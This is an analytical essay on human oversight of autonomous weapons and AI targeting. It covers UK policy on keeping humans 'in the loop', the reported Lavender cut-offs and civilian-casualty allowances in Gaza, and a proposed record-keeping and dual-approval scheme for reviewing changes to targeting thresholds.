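At the end of May 2026, Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that there must be a human in the loop but that forces need to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries won't care about having one. "In the loop" generally means that a person is directly involved in the process (DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). Semafor's summary, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), attributed part of the remark to an unnamed defence official and said Britain was considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets.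 The original report, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, names Carns and says he considered his views consistent with current policy.

He may be right, because the policy is looser than the headlines implied. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 document *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it doesn't say that a person must choose each target. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

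In 2024, the British government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that definition, a missile that picks its own target isn't fully autonomous if officials decide that setting its limits in advance was enough involvement. Britain could therefore give machines a much larger role without formally abandoning that position.

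There is a serious military argument for letting a drone strike without human approval when jamming cuts its link. A rule that a person must approve every strike would make the drone useless just when an enemy may be using weapons without such a rule. The Financial Times also reports that on May 7, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but one theory discussed by Latvia's military was that jamming had confused the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, jamming both prevented people from controlling the strike and made the drones' own targeting worse.

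An exception allowed "when required" would need its own limits. If losing the communications link is enough to take the person out of the decision, an enemy can remove Britain's safeguards by cutting the link. A minister or senior commander should have to authorise the exception for a particular area, type of target and period before launch.

Jessica Dorsey, an international law scholar at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could significantly strain the legal rules for responsibility and civilian protection. Legal experts said no British commitment explicitly bans this.

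The government had already begun a review in February of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems. By October a new government was in place and had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The new government doesn't appear to have announced a replacement for the 2022 wording. Advice on such decisions has changed, however. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, from Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against these programmes, reports that the ministry replaced its AI ethics panel with an AI expert group. It also reports that the ministry granted exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls to a new taskforce for speeding up military AI. These exemptions don't necessarily extend to weapons reviews, so a reviewer would need to ask which controls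 still apply.

### Lavender and the allowances reported in Gaza

The best-known allegations that a military loosened its settings under pressure concern Lavender, software that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. Its use reportedly depended on a confidence cut-off and a limit on civilian deaths, as an autonomous weapon's might. Lavender was not itself an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the strikes and other forces carried them out.

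Most of the allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts The Guardian published at the same time.

According to +972, the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The investigation gave no figure for the rating cut-off, but one officer said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked at a lower cut-off while superiors shouted at them to produce more. At its peak, the system reportedly marked 37,000 people. When staff defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, it also picked out police and civil-defence workers.

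The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender was correct in about 90% of cases. The army then reportedly approved it for widespread use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the account is accurate, the 10% error rate applied only to the cut-off in use during the check. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people and is wrong about 1,000. If staff then lower the cut-off and add 5,000 people with weaker ratings, including 2,000 civilians, the system is wrong about 3,000 of 15,000 people, or 20%, although the approval still refers to 10%. Anyone who moved the cut-off needed to repeat the check.

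The officers told +972 that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. One source told The Guardian that the limit went up and down and was once as low as five.

In December 2024, The New York Times published a separate investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023, within hours of Hamas's attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached 10. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger a total of 500 civilians a day. Officers described this as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, the West Point law professor,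 told the newspaper that subordinates might have read it as a quota. The army removed the daily limit two days later. In November, it halved the number of civilians officers could risk in a strike on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

Israel's military disputes much of this. It told The Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the conditions in international law and the army's own directives. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and doesn't attack when that harm would be excessive. It denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of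 people in their homes.

The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7. It said that its forces had consistently followed the law, and that the war was hardly comparable to others because of the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians.

Two investigations with different sources reported higher casualty allowances, and the military accepts that its rules changed, so commanders very likely loosened the limits. The evidence for the error rate and the moving cut-off is weaker because it comes from a few anonymous officers. +972 also quoted a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Israel's signals-intelligence unit described software that finds likely militants by their resemblance to known ones. That description is hard to reconcile with a mere database, although he also said that people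 made the decisions. Outsiders can't settle these questions because they don't have the settings, the results of the sample or the records of what officers checked.

Even if every strike was lawful, people approving each alleged change separately could miss how the changes interact. Lowering the cut-off adds targets who are less likely to be militants, and raising the allowance permits more bystander deaths per target. When the target turns out to be a civilian, there is no military advantage to weigh against any of those deaths.

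### Checks for a reviewer

A good record would let a reviewer examine each value without trusting the people who chose it. Here is a hypothetical entry for a munition that searches for radars:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Identification threshold lowered from 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Reason | Fog has cleared, and tests in clear weather show that scores of 0.95 are calibrated |
| Owner | The brigade commander, by name |
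| Second approval | A named legal adviser outside the brigade |
| Expiry | 18:00 tomorrow, or as soon as fog returns, then back to 0.99 |
| Evidence | Test report, software version and map version |

The **reason** should explain why this value is better than a stricter one. "We need more targets" doesn't explain that, because it would equally justify lowering the threshold to 0.90 or 0.80. An official goal can create the same pressure. UK Defence Journal describes a report on British targeting which warned that aiming for a set number of targets in a set time risks pushing out human judgement. A reviewer should also check that each decision has its own reason. For example, the Financial Times reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone searches for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, and each of these target types needs its own justification.

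The **owner** of a setting must be able to refuse its value and to see the evidence behind it. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026), Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility fall on different parties. Naming a junior operator as the owner of a threshold that headquarters imposed would create such a gap.

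An **expiry date** stops an emergency value from becoming the normal one. The date has to be programmed into the weapon as well as written in the approval. If the lower threshold expires at 18:00 and a drone takes off at 17:30 for a two-hour flight, the drone should use its onboard clock to restore 0.99 at 18:00, even without a radio link. If the clock fails, the drone should use the stricter value.

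**Separate authority** means that one person can tighten a setting immediately, but loosening it requires approval from a second person who doesn't report to the first. Tightening can also lead to deaths if it leaves friendly troops exposed, so somebody should review it afterwards. It may be unclear which direction is looser for a weight, so any change to one should require both people. Reviewers should compare each value with the one originally approved, not just with the previous one. Four cuts of 0.01 each look minor, but together they lower a threshold from 0.99 to 0.95.

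The **record** has to let investigators work out what the weapon would have done under the approved settings. Militaries have begun to require parts of this. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* calls for "immutable audit trails", meaning logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8 require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help to trace a faulty program, but they wouldn't show which threshold a commander entered at a given time.

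A log that nobody can alter can still contain a false entry or leave out a strike. It will also omit the people who died unless somebody looks for them. In *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), the campaign group Action on Armed Violence criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

Loitering munitions usually destroy their own logs when they explode, so the force should make a sealed copy of the software, maps and settings before each launch and store it where the unit that fires the weapon can't change it. If the weapon can transmit, it should send its last image, score and harm estimate before it strikes. If it can't, investigators can run the sealed copy on images from other aircraft, but they may never learn exactly what the weapon's camera showed.
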